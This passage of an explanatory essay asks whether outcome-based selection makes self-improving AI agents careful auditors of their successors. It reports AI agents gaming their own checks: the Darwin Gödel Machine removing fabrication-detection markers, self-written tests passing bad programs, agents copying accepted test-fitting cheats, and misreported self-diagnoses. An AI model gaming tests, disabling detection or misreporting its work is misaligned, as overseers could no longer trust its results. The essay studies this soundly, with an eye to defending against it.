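The result depended on how long improvements took to appear. In a simpler version of Avida, the researchers controlled whether programs had to cross a fitness valley, meaning they had to get worse before they could get better. Evolved mutation rates were close to the best rate when there was no valley or only a narrow one, but orders of magnitude below it when the valley was wide. In 250 contests across a wide valley, programs with the best rate won 149 times against programs that mutated a quarter as often and lost 24 times, with the rest undecided. When one of the programs with the best rate started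 on the far side of the valley, and so already had the improvement, the programs with the best rate won 242 times and never lost.

In Avida, accurate copying paid off immediately and the benefits of change came later, so selection made the copying too accurate. This result does not show that selection produces too little checking. In audits, however, the benefit of checking often comes later, so selection for immediate benefits would favour skipping the checks. It could also make auditors too strict by rewarding them for rejecting a successor that scores worse today but would have led to something better.

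Later benefits can still decide which lineage wins if they arrive before the lineage that needs them dies out. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, revived a frozen population from a long-running experiment and compared four genetically different strains, two with mutations that later took over the population and two with mutations that later died out. The eventual winners were the weaker competitors at first. The researchers replayed evolution many times from these strains and concluded that the winners had probably won because they had more potential to adapt.

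*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* reports that the eventual losers were 6.3% fitter at the start, but that the eventual winners were 2.1% fitter after 883 generations of separate evolution. Each measurement covered only about seven generations of competition, so the reported experiments did not directly measure how well each lineage survived over the long run.

An experimenter can also make the later benefit matter more often. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who made populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternate between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short stretch of repeated DNA that mutated very easily and acted as a switch between the states. Selection favoured this capacity to change because the experiment repeatedly required the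 same changes. The result is encouraging for auditors facing familiar defects, but less so for those facing unfamiliar ones, because a genetic switch between two known states does little to prepare a lineage for a third.

### Judging a group by its best member

Engineers who use evolution to solve problems have run into the same shrinking mutation rates. To address this, the program in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu, 2022) divides about 100 candidate solutions into groups and gives each group its own mutation rate. It scores each rate by the biggest improvement in its group instead of the average change, and keeps the rates that score best.

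The reason this works is fairly simple. If mutations are small, the problem looks locally like a straight slope, so a random step is as likely to lead up as down. The change in error then follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σg, where σ is the mutation rate and g is the steepness of the slope. On average, mutating more brings no benefit. But the best of q mutations has an expected change of

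−c × σ × g

where c depends on q and is about 1.54 for ten mutations. A higher mutation rate therefore produces a better best result, at least until the steps become too large. Kumar and colleagues prove that the mutation rate favoured by this rule is above zero, whereas no such guarantee exists for the average.

On standard test problems, the method did better than nearly all its practical rivals, and its mutation rates closely matched those chosen by a search that looked 100 generations ahead. A version that used group averages did worse. But an older rule of thumb beat the method at classifying images, and the method failed on a control task. The researchers suspect that rewards in that task were too rare to distinguish good mutation rates from bad ones.

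Whether selecting whole groups favours careful auditors depends on how each group's results are combined. Judging a group by its best member would probably backfire. In the earlier model, 5% of successors were defective and the careful auditor led by 0.49 points on average. If each auditor instead handled ten successors and only the best one counted, a missed defect would hardly ever affect the result, but the extra checking would still take 0.25 points off every score. The careful auditor would then fall about 0.1 points behind the empty one. If only the worst of the ten counted, the careful auditor would lead by nearly 3 points, but auditors would also gain from refusing anything risky.

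### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-improving coding agents apply these ideas to programs built around language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Zhang and colleagues, starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files. The system keeps an archive of every version that still works. Each round, it picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few successors, but any agent can be picked. A language model reads the parent's log from a task, often one the parent failed, and proposes an improvement. The parent then makes the change to its own code, and the system tests the new agent on coding tasks.

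After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the original. In a separate run, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a task and using another model to choose the best. They used this form of checking on solutions to coding tasks, not on their successors. The coding gains carried over to other benchmarks and models, though the system gamed its measure in one reported case.

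The archive allowed time for benefits to appear in later descendants, as in the bacterial experiment. The best agent's ancestry included two versions that scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the highest score in 80 rounds was only about 23%. A setup that kept the archive but had the original agent make all the changes reached about 39%.

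The benchmark and the archive's fixed rules, rather than the parent agent, determine whether a successor is accepted. The system therefore selects agents for coding ability and perhaps for the ability to produce good successors. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two go together, since modifying an agent is a coding task.

### Scoring an agent by its lineage

Wang and colleagues questioned that assumption. A high-scoring agent may produce poor successors, and a mediocre one may start a lineage that keeps improving. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its whole lineage, or clade, a term that comes from the biologist Julian Huxley. They call the relevant quantity clade metaproductivity (CMP). If the search ends by choosing the best agent, it is:

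CMP(a) = the expected value of max U(a′), over all a′ in the lineage of a

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and the expectation covers all the ways in which the search might continue. Nobody can observe this in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the lineage / tasks attempted by the lineage

For example, suppose agent A has solved 30 of 60 tasks, and its successors have solved 18 of another 60. Agent B has solved 24 of 60, and its successors have solved 63 of 120. A scores higher on its own tasks, 50% to 40%, but when each agent's results are combined with its successors', B's lineage scores higher, about 48% to 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose to develop B further.

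The system chooses which agent to develop partly by chance. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the success rate of that agent's lineage, and it develops the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for lineages with fewer results, so the system still sometimes picks new lineages. The system also tests agents one task at a time instead of running a whole batch on every new agent. It creates new agents only while the number of agents is no greater than the number of tests raised to the power 0.6, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

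The estimate is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best descendant. Wang and colleagues reduce the mismatch by giving more tests to agents that are already doing well, so that those agents have more weight in the lineage's average.

#### What the theorem assumes

The system's name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. Theorem 1 in Wang and colleagues' paper states that anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the machine's decisions, under four main assumptions:

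- Only the final agent's performance counts.
- Performance means success on tasks that can be repeated under the same conditions.
- Finding proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

The proof also requires a known, finite budget and full knowledge of how to measure success. At each step, this version of the Gödel machine chooses whether to develop the parent or its one child next, and it can't go back to an earlier ancestor. The final agent must therefore belong to the lineage of the one it chooses, so each option's CMP equals the expected final performance from choosing it. The best decision is then to pick the option with the higher CMP, keeping the parent if they are equal.

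The theorem doesn't show how well the estimate works, since it assumes that the true values are known. Its first assumption also makes it a poor guide to auditing. If an agent leaks passwords for a month and a better successor then replaces it, the leak doesn't count. CMP also doesn't penalise a lineage for ten dangerous descendants if the eleventh is excellent. Averaging the lineage's results would at least count the dangerous descendants against it, provided that the tests detected the danger. The rough estimate may therefore be better for selecting auditors than the quantity it estimates.

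#### How well lineages predict improvement

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared it with the best success rate that each agent's descendants reached. They excluded the agent's own results and the entire branch containing the best descendant, so that the estimate couldn't include the answer. For two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the prediction was the agent's own score. The weighted correlations give more importance to predictions based on more tests.

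| Predictor | SWE-bench subset, weighted | SWE-bench subset, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Lineage's results, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The lineage's results were the better predictor in every column, but on SWE-bench the advantage was small without the weighting. The comparison is also indirect, because an agent's own score is available as soon as someone tests it, while the lineage's record starts out the same as that score and takes time to build up. Relatives also share code, so one branch may predict another because both inherited a good file editor. In that case, the lineage's record would be useful for finding strong agents but wouldn't show that their ancestor was good at improving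 itself.

Wang and colleagues allowed each method up to 800 task attempts. On the 60-task SWE-bench subset, all three methods started at 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, only two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which solved 53.3%. SICA's solved 50.0%, although SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts. On Polyglot, the scores rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. The difference in computing time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 1,231 and 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though some of this saving came from running tests and modifications in parallel.

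A longer run, with 8,000 attempts at all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark that weren't used in the search, compared with 34.8% for the original agent. Judging agents by their lineages evidently produces capable coders, but here too the benchmark was the only check on successors.

### Whether the agents learned from their failures

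A rising score could mean that the agents were getting better at diagnosing their own faults, which would be a useful skill for an auditor. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. When the system bases a modification on a failed task, it picks the task at random from those the parent agent failed. If the diagnosis helps fix that failure, the new agent should solve the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

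The diagnosis didn't raise the success rate on the chosen tasks. Across 145 modifications in six runs, the new agents solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the others. The difference could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. But if the diagnosis had raised the success rate on chosen tasks by 8 points, He's test would have had an 89% chance of detecting the increase.

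The modifications may still have been useful. They were meant to be general improvements, and one that helped with every task equally would show no difference in He's test. In one case, three unrelated failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That was probably a good idea, but the agent hardly needed those particular failures to think of it.

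Most modifications did about as much harm as good. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical modification fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Higher-scoring agents didn't make better modifications, although Zhang and colleagues' assumption suggests they would.

Selection among random modifications could explain the score's rise from 20% to 50%. A simulation of the search used the real system's rules for choosing parents and adding agents to the archive, but with modifications whose true average benefit was zero. Each one made an agent better or worse at random, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points after allowing for noise in the tests. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the median highest score was 51%, and 90% of runs ended between 37% and 65%.

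By a rough calculation, if ten random modifications have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of them should improve the score by nearly 10 points. Three rounds of keeping the best of ten would raise a score from 20% to almost 50% if the tests were perfectly accurate.

The simulations also came close to the scores of the two comparison runs. In the run where the original agent made all the modifications, the simulated median was 44% and the real score was 39%. In the run without an archive, they were 24% and 23%. The simulation's settings came from the same runs it was meant to reproduce, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The match shows that selection among random changes is enough to explain the rise, but it doesn't rule out that the agents also became better at improving themselves.

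The logs contain one sign of a trait that helps descendants. When agents modified themselves, the share of attempts that produced a working successor rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When the original agent made all the modifications, the share fell from 42% to 23%. He's interpretation is that the original agent became less reliable as the code it was modifying changed, while agents that modified themselves kept up with the changes. But an agent could produce a working successor every time and still miss subtler defects.

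#### When feedback did help

Feedback on failures had a clearer effect in the controlled experiments by He. In the first, the small language model Qwen3-4B revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. With the new instructions, it answered that question correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other questions it had failed. Yet overall scores fell by 19 points on average, because the revisions made the model get many questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Often it had rewritten a line that kept its answers short and in the required format.

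The results were better when He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as one to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten. The revisions then fixed 61% of the questions shown and 24% of other failures, and the overall score rose by 5.4 points. One faulty rule could cause many failures, so correcting it helped with other questions besides the one that had exposed it.

Some diagnoses were still wrong. Another planted rule told the model to write counts as words, so it answered "five" where the test required "5". In six of the 12 cases, the model had followed the rule but blamed the failure on not following it. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two made the faulty rule stricter. The written diagnoses looked like checking, but they would have misled anyone who trusted them.

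A second experiment changed only the feedback. Qwen3-4B fixed a question 20 points more often when it was shown the failure on that question than when it was shown a similar failure. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. In a third setting, an agent wrote programs using faulty tools. Its score on new questions rose by 11.2 points when He's procedure pointed it to the tool responsible for a failure, but by only 4.4 when it was free to rewrite everything. Much of the benefit came from being told which tool was at fault, which a real auditor would have to find out for itself.

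He also tried a simple audit, which tested up to three revisions on separate questions and kept the first that did no worse than the original. With Phi-4-mini, complete rewrites broke 14.0% of correct answers without the audit and 9.6% with it. The improvement came from the outside test removing some of the worse revisions, not from the model getting better at revising its instructions.

### What lineage-level selection adds

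If agents approved their own successors, a missed defect would lower the auditor's lineage score, even if the harm appeared several successors later. Pooling results also reduces noise. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 6.5 points for a score based on 60 tasks and about 2 points for a lineage with 660 attempts.

But a precise score for a lineage doesn't show why it succeeded. All the agents in these searches descend from a single original, so a group of 80 may include only a few lineages that have been separate for long. If one lineage has both careful auditors and a better file editor, a thousand more tests will confirm that it is ahead but won't show which of the two was responsible.

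A rising score does not show that agents have become careful. In He's simulations, the highest score typically rose from 20% to about 51% even though the agents never diagnosed a fault or checked a successor.

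## Results the agent can influence

In He's simulations, a change could make an agent better or worse at the tests, but it couldn't alter the tests. Many real agents can affect how their results are measured. Selection then favours anything that raises the measurement, including tricks that don't improve the work. This is a worse problem than noise, because more data will average out noise but won't correct a measurement that agents have learned to influence.

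### Passing a test without the tested quality

Even very simple programs can evolve to behave differently when someone tests them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of this kind from researchers who evolve programs, including one from Charles Ofria, who was studying how small self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations. Ofria didn't want the programs to get faster at copying, so after each mutation the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

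Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time. A program that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage as the experiment ran, and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. The equivalent for auditors would be to watch successors in use, which is harder to fool than a separate test but allows some harm before anyone can react.

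In another example, which is close to an empty audit, researchers evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison by eating them. Food and poison always alternated, so some high-scoring networks ignored almost everything they could sense and did the opposite of whatever had last been right. If every second successor in a test had a planted defect, an auditor could get a perfect Youden's index by alternating its verdicts, and an index of zero as soon as the order became random.

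Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. Other researchers have checked this for one of the systems, GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes random edits and gives more offspring to versions that pass more tests. GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, since an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, one version deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores.

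GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, but *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct repairs for only two. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported repairs gave the right output even on the tests' own inputs, because some tests checked only that the program had exited normally. Another 110 repairs gave the right output on every test input, but 104 of them amounted to deleting part of the program, and some deletions opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete code, and it correctly repaired three defects.

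They also added test cases that exposed the bad repairs, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had failed to fix. It produced no repairs, possibly because it had almost no correct ones to find. A later system could in principle construct correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those were within GenProg's reach. Most defects also came with just one failing test, so selection couldn't distinguish a nearly correct repair from a useless one until a version passed that test.

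Self-improving agents built on language models have also interfered with checks. Besides their coding experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop language models from claiming results from tools they never used, a common fault. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the system developed countermeasures, such as flagging agents that falsely claimed to have run tests, but in some cases it removed the markers that the detection relied on. The check then found no fabrications, whether or not there were any. The Decoder calls the removal deliberate, but a search that keeps whatever lowers the number of detected fabrications would favour such an edit even if it arose by accident.

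### When agents write their own tests

People wrote the tests in the GenProg experiments, but self-improving agents often write their own because nobody can produce a new specification after every edit. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent revises its tests along with its work. The researchers used seven language models and five Atari games. Each run began with a weak game-playing program and some tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and the latest results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The new tests gave the new program a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers separately measured how well the final program played 30 full games under conditions the model never saw, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous action.

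All 35 pairs of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that lost every point and scored −21, just below the random average of −20.7, so the count slightly overstates the failure. Still, the self-scores didn't distinguish good programs from bad. GPT-5.5 finished with a self-score of 1.00 in all five games, but its Ms. Pac-Man program scored 879, almost three times the random average, while its Seaquest program scored 0, against a random average of 68. All seven models are now well behind the strongest ones, so newer models may write better tests.

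Some models never found a good program, and others found one and then lost it. In one run of the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its program passed nearly all of the model's own tests throughout. This can happen without cheating. If the model has a wrong idea of how the ball bounces, it may build the same mistake into both the program and the tests, and the program will then pass.

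#### A limit on what the agent's own evidence can show

Guo and colleagues state a limit for any rule that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a successor that is no worse than its predecessor, and β the chance of accepting one that is worse. Then:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

P₊ is the probability distribution of the evidence if the successor is sound, and P₋ is the distribution if it is worse. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P₊ and P₋. It is 0 if sound and worse successors produce each piece of evidence equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same evidence.

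Any rule accepts after some kinds of evidence and rejects after the rest. It accepts a sound successor with probability 1 − α and a worse one with probability β. These probabilities can't differ by more than TV, and rearranging this gives the formula.

Youden's index is 1 − α − β, so by the formula it can't exceed TV. Suppose 95% of sound successors pass all of an agent's own tests, but so do 90% of the worse ones, and an auditor knows only whether a successor passed. TV is then 0.05, so the auditor's index can't exceed 0.05, however much it reasons. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound successors, it will miss at least 90% of the worse ones.

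As Guo and colleagues point out, an agent's own tests can still be informative. An agent that wrote more revealing tests would raise TV, which would raise the limit. But selecting on self-scores wouldn't encourage agents to write such tests, because the easiest way to get a high self-score is to write a test that every program passes.

### Sealed acceptance

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to let a sealed test decide. The software that runs the experiment holds a fixed set of game situations that the agent can't see or change, and these also differ from the ones used for the final measurement. Each round then works as follows:

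1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The system rejects the submission if it fails basic validity checks.
3. The system runs the agent's tests and records the self-score, which doesn't affect the verdict.
4. It plays the current program and the new one in the hidden situations, giving average scores b and c.
5. It sets a tolerance, which is either a fixed minimum or a fixed share of b, whichever is larger.
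6. It accepts the new program and tests if c is at least b minus the tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the old program and the old tests.
7. It tells the agent only whether it accepted the submission.

The tolerance keeps a sound program from being rejected because of bad luck, but it also allows a slow decline. With a tolerance of 10%, a program that scores 20 could be replaced by one that scores 18, and that one by another that scores 16.2. After ten such steps the score would be about 7. Ofria's final fix didn't have this weakness, because it compared each program with its ancestors, not just its parent.

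Guo and colleagues ran their most detailed comparison on Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5. Each figure below is the average final score of three runs. For the column "Own tests decide", the system also kept the old program and tests after a rejection, but the agent's tests determined the verdict.

| Model | No protection | Own tests decide | Sealed test | Sealed test, scores revealed |
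|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

All six models did better with the sealed test than with no protection, but the individual figures are unreliable. Doubao's three runs with the sealed test spanned 52 points. Guo and colleagues also tried two rules meant to make agents' own tests stricter. One forbade weakening a test, and the other required tests that a trivial program would fail. Under each rule, four of the six models did worse than with no protection.

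These conditions didn't all give the models the same number of attempts. A smaller comparison with four models did, and the average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided and 15.4 with the sealed test. So keeping the old version whenever the new one did badly on the agent's own tests gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the sealed test gave. This weakens the paper's title's case against self-written tests, at least for Breakout. All three methods found programs that were about equally good at their peak, but without protection the models tended to overwrite them later.

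On three other games, the sealed test improved 9 of 12 results, left 2 unchanged and made 1 slightly worse. Both unchanged results came from Pong programs that lost every point with or without the sealed test, so there was no skill for the test to protect.

#### Revealing the scores, and a sealed test that misled

Telling the models their sealed-test scores after a rejection lowered the final result for five of the six models and raised it for none. The average across the six fell from 21.5 to 15.4, and Doubao ended up below its unprotected result. This is probably because the scores helped the models adjust their programs to the hidden situations, which made the programs play worse in general. With only three runs per model, chance may account for some of the difference.

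A test can also mislead while it stays sealed. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second program that the sealed test accepted scored 14.2 on that test, up from 12.7 for the first, but 13.8 in the final measurement, down from 17.6. The sealed test then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0, so the worse of the two accepted programs stayed in place. The test ranked these two programs in the wrong order because its hidden situations were a limited sample, not because anyone had manipulated it.

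### Why one test can't judge every successor

The more successors someone tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck. If each bad successor has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) limits this risk by setting an error budget for the whole run. If the chance of a wrong acceptance at each verdict is at most δᵢ, whatever happened before, the chance of any wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the δᵢ. A 5% budget split evenly over 20 verdicts allows each a 0.25% chance of a wrong acceptance. Rejected successors count against the budget too, because each could have been wrongly accepted.

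Such a budget makes testing much more expensive. Lu's rule for a single verdict compares the old and new agents on m fresh tasks, with scores from 0 to 1, and accepts the new one only if its average lead is greater than:

√(2 ln(1/δ) / m)

One verdict with δ = 5% needs about 2,400 tasks for a lead of 5 percentage points to be enough. With δ = 0.25%, each verdict needs about 4,800, so 20 verdicts need about 96,000 fresh tasks. The formula assumes worst-case variation in scores, and less conservative statistical methods could reduce these numbers, but dividing the 5% budget across 20 verdicts would still increase the number of tasks each one needs.

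Using the same hidden test for every candidate saves tasks, but Lu shows with a small example that keeping the test secret isn't enough to make this safe. Suppose the test is a single task drawn at random from 20, and each of 20 candidates can solve a different one of those tasks and nothing else. Each candidate starts with a 5% chance of passing, but every rejection rules out one task, so if the first nine candidates fail, the tenth has a 1 in 11 chance. One of the 20 is certain to pass, although it can solve only 5% of the tasks. Drawing a new task for each candidate would reduce the chance that any of them passes to 64%.

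Guo and colleagues reused their sealed test in every round, so, as Lu notes, their method still needs an argument that reuse doesn't spoil the test. Giving only a verdict slows the leak of information but doesn't stop it. When the sealed test was wrong, it showed an improvement of 1.5 points while the program got 3.8 points worse. If such an error comes from a difference between the test and the conditions of use, fresh tasks of the same kind won't fix it and will only make people more confident in the wrong answer. Lu's full rule therefore also requires the new agent's lead to exceed an allowance for this mismatch, and someone has to justify that allowance with evidence from outside the test.

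### Good successors that fail the test

A rule strict enough to satisfy such a budget will reject many good successors. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, applied a strict rule to 288 attempts by agents to improve their own prompts, code and tools for data-science programming problems. Results on 48 tasks had to show, with statistical confidence, that a change would add at least 5 points to the success rate by fixing failures, and that it wouldn't alter the results on already solved tasks by more than a set amount. Only two changes passed. When the researchers later tested all the working versions on 56 other tasks, three times each, between 26% and 39% met the target, depending on how the agents had produced the changes.

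About 95 changes met the target, and the rule had rejected 93 of them. It had also rejected every change that missed the target, so its sensitivity was perfect, but its Youden's index was only about 0.02, barely above the 0 an auditor would get by rejecting everything. This probably makes the rule look worse than it was. Some of the 95 may have met the target by luck, and the target was lenient about solved tasks, allowing their success rates to shift by an average of up to 50 points. When Cai and colleagues ran further tests on the three changes with the strongest later evidence, they could confirm only one, which raised the overall success rate by at least 5.6 points. In the original test, this change had appeared to add 14.6 points by fixing failures, but the lower bound on that estimate was 3.8, so the rule rejected it.

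Strict rules can even block all further improvement. Suppose an agent solves 96% of its tasks, and a rule lets a change alter up to 5% of the results on the tasks it solves. If the rule must count every alteration as a loss, a change could lower the score by 4.8 points. Fixing every remaining failure would add only 4 points, so even a perfect successor couldn't pass. Cai and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much each candidate actually loses on solved tasks. Testing still requires more runs as agents improve. In the worst case, the minimum number of runs they derive doubles every time the agent halves its distance from a perfect score.

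How strict an agent should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Rejecting 93 good changes to avoid a bad one is silly for an agent that plays Breakout, though it may be reasonable for one with access to people's passwords. But a lineage that accepts two changes in 288 also leaves very few successors for selection to act on.

### What auditors learn from each other's records

In a lineage, later auditors may be able to read what earlier ones did and whether the system accepted it. In 17 experiments with programming problems, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how language models respond to such records. In each problem, one visible test had a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. But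 the system normally labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even with no example to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

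Catching a cheat afterwards reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which made it an excellent auditor of those cheats by the definition used here. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Timing mattered too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

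The models differed a great deal. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But test-fitting is fairly common outside such experiments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes agents that hard-code the answers to tests or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes while mentioning that their instructions forbid it.

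Vaid's agents were programmers, and nobody selected or retrained them, so applying the results to a chain of auditors takes some guesswork. If auditors behave similarly, one empty audit that the system accepts could lead many later auditors to submit empty audits too. Blocking the bad successor wouldn't prevent this, because the audit that approved it would still be in the record. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would help.

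How far cheating spreads depends on what each agent passes on. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Passing on short notes instead of full logs might therefore make a lineage safer, although its auditors would also learn less from careful predecessors.

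Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. That would stop some cheats, but *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests did little to improve the detection of cheating in programming tasks. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases. This is probably because an agent can solve a problem correctly and add one line to satisfy a faulty test. Hidden tests with other inputs will never trigger that line, but anyone who reads the code can see it.

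### Blocking bad successors without teaching care

A sealed test can keep bad successors out of use even if no auditor becomes more careful, and under outcome-only selection it may make auditors less careful. In the earlier model, with 5% of successors defective, a careful audit prevented 0.74 points of harm on average and used an extra 0.25 points' worth of computing. If a sealed test blocks 95% of the defects that auditors miss, the careful audit prevents only 0.04 points of harm but still uses the extra 0.25, so the empty auditor comes out 0.21 points ahead. The empty auditor comes out ahead whenever the sealed test catches more than about two-thirds of the missed defects.

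As long as the sealed test works, users may not notice the difference. But the test removes auditors' incentive to look for any defects, including those it can't detect, such as a password leak. One way to preserve the incentive is to penalise auditors whenever the sealed test blocks a successor they approved. In this example, careful auditors would regain the lead if the penalty were slightly more than 6 points per block.

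Auditors would also need to find out what they had missed, and a bare rejection gives them very little information about that. In the long Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received 19 rejections in a row and never proposed a program that came close to the current one. Lu measured how much more it can help to be shown a specific failure, using a simple search program that repaired small logical programs with eight inputs. The search took 1,094 attempts on average when the checker returned only "right" or "wrong", and about ten when it also returned an input on which the repair failed, though the search then did more computation between attempts.

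Lu's checker could safely reveal these failures because it tested every possible input, so any repair that passed had to be correct. Guo and colleagues' sealed test covered only a sample of game situations, and revealing even the average scores seems to have made the final programs worse. Most audits of AI agents will also cover only a sample, since nobody can test a successor on everything it might do. An auditor that sees which defects it missed may learn to look for that kind of defect, or it may just learn to recognise the test's examples, and its test score would rise either way.

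## What outcome rewards teach language models about checking

The searches described so far keep or discard whole agents. Reinforcement learning instead selects among a single model's attempts. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is used for tasks with answers a program can check, such as arithmetic or coding, the model tries each problem several times, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote in its better attempts. One run can involve more than 100,000 scored attempts, compared with 8,000 in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's longer search, so outcome-only selection has a much better chance of working here.

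### Checking that nobody rewarded

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with rewards only for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. It gave no specific reward for checking. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions, rechecked its steps and sometimes switched approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

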